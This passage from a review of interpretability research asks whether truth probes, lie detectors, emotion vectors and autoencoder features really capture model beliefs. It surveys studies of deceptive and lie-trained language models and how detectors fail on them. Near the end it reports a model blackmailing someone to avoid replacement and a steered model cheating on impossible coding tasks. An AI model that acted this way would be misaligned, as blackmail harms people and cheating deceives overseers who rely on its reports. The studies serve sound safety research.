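A model can carry information that it never uses, like the tense information in the network that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's views, and he doesn't invest according to them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as representing a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern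 for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy on human labels tests only the first condition.

### Labels for truth and labels for belief

It isn't obvious what would count as a belief in a language model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the practical definition that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. Truth probes are meant to find such beliefs, but researchers train them on statements that people have labelled true or false.

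People can label a statement reliably only if there is no dispute about whether it is true, as with a statement about which country Tripoli is in. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this makes it very hard to separate truth from other properties. Among undisputed statements, the true ones also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detects any of these properties will score about as well as one that detects what the model represents as true. Debated statements, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, could help to separate these properties from truth, but nobody can label them with confidence.

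Label errors can favour the wrong probe. One standard dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best a simplification. If the statement is labelled "true", a probe that tracks common belief will be scored as correct, while a probe that tracks what a better-informed model believes may be scored as wrong.

Their experiments with LLaMA 30B suggest that this happens in practice. Probes that had not been trained on scientific facts classified 81% to 83% of them correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites later work in which training on both affirmative and negated statements separated a general truth direction from one that depends on negation. Such training keeps negation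 from being confused with truth, but other properties still coincide with truth in the data.

Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem either. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2022, trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. It requires the probe's two probabilities to add up to 1 and to be far apart, without saying which statement is true. But the probabilities of many other properties also add up in this way. For any statement *x*,

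$$P(x\text{ is true and widely believed})+P(x\text{ is false or not widely believed})=1.$$

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

### Whose beliefs should count in a role-play?

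Suppose a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat. Whether this is a lie depends on whose beliefs count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users read the same false content whatever the reason. Under this definition the flat-earth statement is a lie, but someone who thinks a model in character holds the character's beliefs would label it honest.

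Researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including an astrologer and a medieval physician, and from the same models as ordinary assistants. One researcher checked the answers by hand. In the first version, the instruction to play a character revealed the label, because false answers always followed such an instruction and true answers never did. The researchers therefore added a second version, in which true and false answers both followed the same character instruction. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly in the second version.

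To find out why, they built three datasets in which the false answer has a property that usually accompanies true ones.

| Property of the false answer | How the dataset produces it |
|---|---|
| The model finds it more likely | Earlier examples reward wrong answers |
| It matches a character's belief | The instruction says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so |
| It obeys an instruction | The prompt asks for square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]" |

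Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed all three, but its training data included correct answers that break an instruction, so its success on the last test is less surprising. The researchers also dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. This avoids testing models on facts they don't have, but it means we can't use the data to distinguish a probe for the assistant's beliefs from a probe for the facts.

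Other studies found similar coincidences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so only the false ones did what the user expected. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on these statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examined probes trained only in settings where a model has to be truthful. The correct answer is then also the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe can learn either. When the model had to deceive, these probes still tracked the correct answer at middle layers and reversed only at later ones. A below-chance score at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

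A role-playing model may carry information about both truth and the character's views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate false claims that people in a historical period believed from claims that were false even by the standards of the time. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of the paper's truth probe. The paper acknowledges that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of belief.

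### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Falsehood is not the same as deception, since people can say false things by mistake or mislead others with true statements. For example, "I didn't see him this morning" may be true but mislead someone who needs to know about last night. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some of three open models could reliably deceive with statements that weren't false. A prompt set labelled for falsehood would treat those answers as negative examples.

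Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A stick insect misleads birds without any plan, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation, for example by making Alice suspicious, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

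Role-play makes the labels more doubtful. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's question about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the site was secure. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the response also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if the model were writing a story. When asked directly, larger and newer models mostly described such prompts as implausible as real instructions, although Smith and colleagues note that the question may have prompted this answer.

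An instruction can also change what the model treats as true. Gemini kept to its assigned identity even under questioning when it was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, but it was easier to get out of character when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be better described as sincere than as a lie. A researcher who assumed that the identity Gemini gave in an ordinary conversation still applied would have labelled the answer wrongly.

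In another test, a user says that the right answer to a virology question will help to build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. A label based only on the wrong letter would count this as deception, although the model's output disclosed the disruption.

These cases are hard to settle because we usually infer what someone believes from what they want and do. A dog that heads for an unattended sandwich probably believes it is food, since we know dogs want food. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation it can act only by making statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that models acting as software agents may give better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But behaviour outside constructed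 tests has more possible explanations, so it can be just as hard to label.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also train a model to deceive and label its statements as lies on the basis of that training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned to produce that sentence automatically, or it may now treat the sky as green.

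Researchers trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model uses the feminine form *allée*. This translation is stronger evidence of its belief than the denial or the training instruction alone, because the model uses the information in a different task.

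Three lie detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the two detectors from earlier studies fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the third, a new probe that reads activations after the question "did you lie?", fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the trained models for reasoning that reveals the lie.

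According to Cooney and colleagues, researchers can show that a model is lying only by showing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. The training also shaped the models' written reasoning, so the models could have learned to write about a hidden belief as another trained habit. Tests on new tasks make this less likely, because the models that hide the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of new prompts that encouraged but did not require them to do so.

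Asking a model about itself isn't a reliable check. According to a summary of *Did you lie?* on the forum LessWrong, the standard Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 17% to 27% of questions about hidden goals, training in concealment and similar behaviours. Many earlier test models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, so a "yes" from one of them might come from the same tendency and be correct only by chance.

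### What the emotion vectors follow

It is also unclear whose state an emotion label describes. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, so the vectors reflect how the model itself associates text with each emotion word.

To test whether the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, the researchers changed only a number in the prompt. As the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. A classifier that relied only on words would struggle with this test, because almost all the words stay the same.

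The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant at that point in the text. In conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply predicted activity during the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). If annotators mark a message as angry and a researcher reads the activations just before a soothing answer, a low anger score there wouldn't show that the model had missed the user's anger.

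Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character had a given emotion but sometimes hid it, discussed a neutral topic or talked about other people. They used a probe to identify the character's emotion from 15 options. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 76% of the time when the emotion was hidden and 39% when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7% for guessing.

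The probe had worked by the usual standard, but its activity was very low on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model could retrieve the emotion from earlier text when needed.

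### Do models and people have the same emotion concepts?

The emotion vectors vary mainly along two directions, which resemble the pleasantness and intensity that psychologists use to describe emotions. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study, positions along these directions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might give a similar arrangement. The match is a useful check that the vectors reflect what the words mean, but weak evidence about any emotional state of the model.

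Broad agreement can also hide differences within each concept. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asked 72 people in the US and eight models to imagine 270 everyday situations, each involving one of 15 named emotions. They rated every situation on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort needed. A classifier that predicted the emotion from these ratings had an F1, averaged over emotions, of 0.26 for people and 0.63 to 0.80 for the models. The models tended to give similar ratings to two situations involving guilt, and their ratings separated guilt from shame more clearly than people's did.

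Part of the human spread could come from the method. About four people rated each situation, and different people rated different situations, whereas each model rated them all. The researchers report that their results hold after controlling for this sampling noise. Leaving the emotion's name out of the models' prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

These differences show why agreement with majority labels would be poor evidence that a model shares people's concepts. A majority vote removes much of the human variation that the study measured, so a model that separates emotions sharply could still match the majority labels very well. The differences are in answers, not activations, so they don't show that the vectors for guilt and shame are further apart than they should be.

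Individual texts can also differ from the overall pattern. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found directions for emotions using sentences rewritten to express those emotions, then compared the directions with eight human-labelled datasets. The average activations for each emotion pointed in similar directions, with mean cosines of 0.83 to 0.94. But probes trained in the resulting space predicted the human labels with an average accuracy of only 0.39 to 0.47. Annotator disagreement may account for some of the errors, and the datasets have different emotion categories, so the figures can't be compared with a single chance level.

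### Matching features to human concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they needn't correspond to anything people have a word for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a way to test this correspondence for images. Their data included bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern.

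The researchers first look for the feature whose activity best matches an attribute's labels, measured by F1. One concept may be split over several features. For "striped belly", one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies. The researchers can therefore add the feature that best covers the remaining examples, up to three features in total, and they count the group as active if any of its features is active. Larger autoencoders are more likely to produce an accidental match, so the researchers subtract the score of an autoencoder with random weights.

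A good match could still come from something that accompanies the attribute, such as the background. They therefore had an image generator change one attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and keep the same bird, pose and background. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each Δ is the share of image pairs in which the matched group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. Suppose the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of the pairs and off in 5%, while the "solid" group switches on in 10% and off in 40%. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30), or 0.85, out of a maximum of 2.

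For birds, the match to human labels and the score on edited images often agreed, but not always. For one type of autoencoder, the match improved as the number of features rose to 2,048, while the score peaked early and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes from which the generator removed an object, a better match hardly predicted a better score. The autoencoder that best matches human labels may therefore have features that respond poorly when the attribute itself changes.

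The edits test whether a feature responds to an attribute in the image, but not whether the vision model uses that feature, because nobody changed the feature and observed the model's output.

### What a mismatch can show

If no autoencoder feature matches the label "sarcasm", that is evidence against any single feature of that autoencoder standing for sarcasm as the annotators understood it, but the model may still have the concept. In the bird study, ordinary probes on the same activations matched the attributes much better than any autoencoder's features did, so the information was present in another form.

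A feature that matches no label may be meaningless, or it may represent something nobody annotated. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their method. If annotators mark only "anger", a feature for anger about lateness will miss most positive examples and get a low F1, even if it is perfectly consistent. Reading the texts that activate the feature can reveal the narrower concept, which people can then label and test on new texts.

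The main objection to using human labels as the standard is that the results depend on annotation. Reichman and colleagues aimed to derive the structure of emotion from the model rather than from a psychological theory. But their sentences had been rewritten to express a list of named emotions, so human categories shaped the result before the analysis began. Even a fully unsupervised method produces features that someone has to describe in words.

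Klotz and colleagues defend human labels by arguing that an interpretation should make sense to people. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with features that no one understands, and several automatic measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones. Human concepts also fit some parts of language models well. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that respond to concepts such as "cat" and compared how those concepts are organised in the model with how people organise them, as inferred from behaviour. The model's organisation matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's, and more closely than the organisation based on sparse autoencoder features did.

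Human labels are the right standard for testing whether a feature detects what people call anger, because that depends on how people use the word. They can't establish that anger is one of the categories the model itself relies on.

### What causal tests add

Steering can test whether a model's behaviour depends on a direction, which is close to Harding's condition that the model uses the pattern. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 of their emotion vectors, the vectors whose activation had correlated more strongly with the model's preference for an activity also raised that preference more (a correlation of 0.85). The uncle's reversed forecasts would fail such a test, because changing them would not affect his investments.

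Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an early version of the model in situations where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They report that it did so 22% of the time without steering, more often with the "desperate" vector and less often with "calm". Moderate steering with "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company the secret it could have used as a threat. A test at a single strength could have missed this change.

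When researchers steered the model with the "desperate" vector on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it cheated more, but some of the accompanying text was composed and methodical. Annotators would probably not have labelled that text as desperate. The steering result is better evidence of what influenced the model's behaviour than their labels would be, because the researchers changed the vector's strength themselves.

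Steering results may still not reflect how a model ordinarily behaves. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, so it may have produced states that rarely occur otherwise. Steering one concept can also affect others, as it did in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues. It helps to also remove the direction and check whether the behaviour changes, though the model may have the same information elsewhere. Neither test shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress.

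A causal effect also doesn't establish what to call the vector. The "desperate" vector increased blackmail and cheating, but a vector for urgency might do the same, and many desperate characters are in a hurry. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need human-labelled texts that show urgency without desperation, and others that show desperation without urgency.
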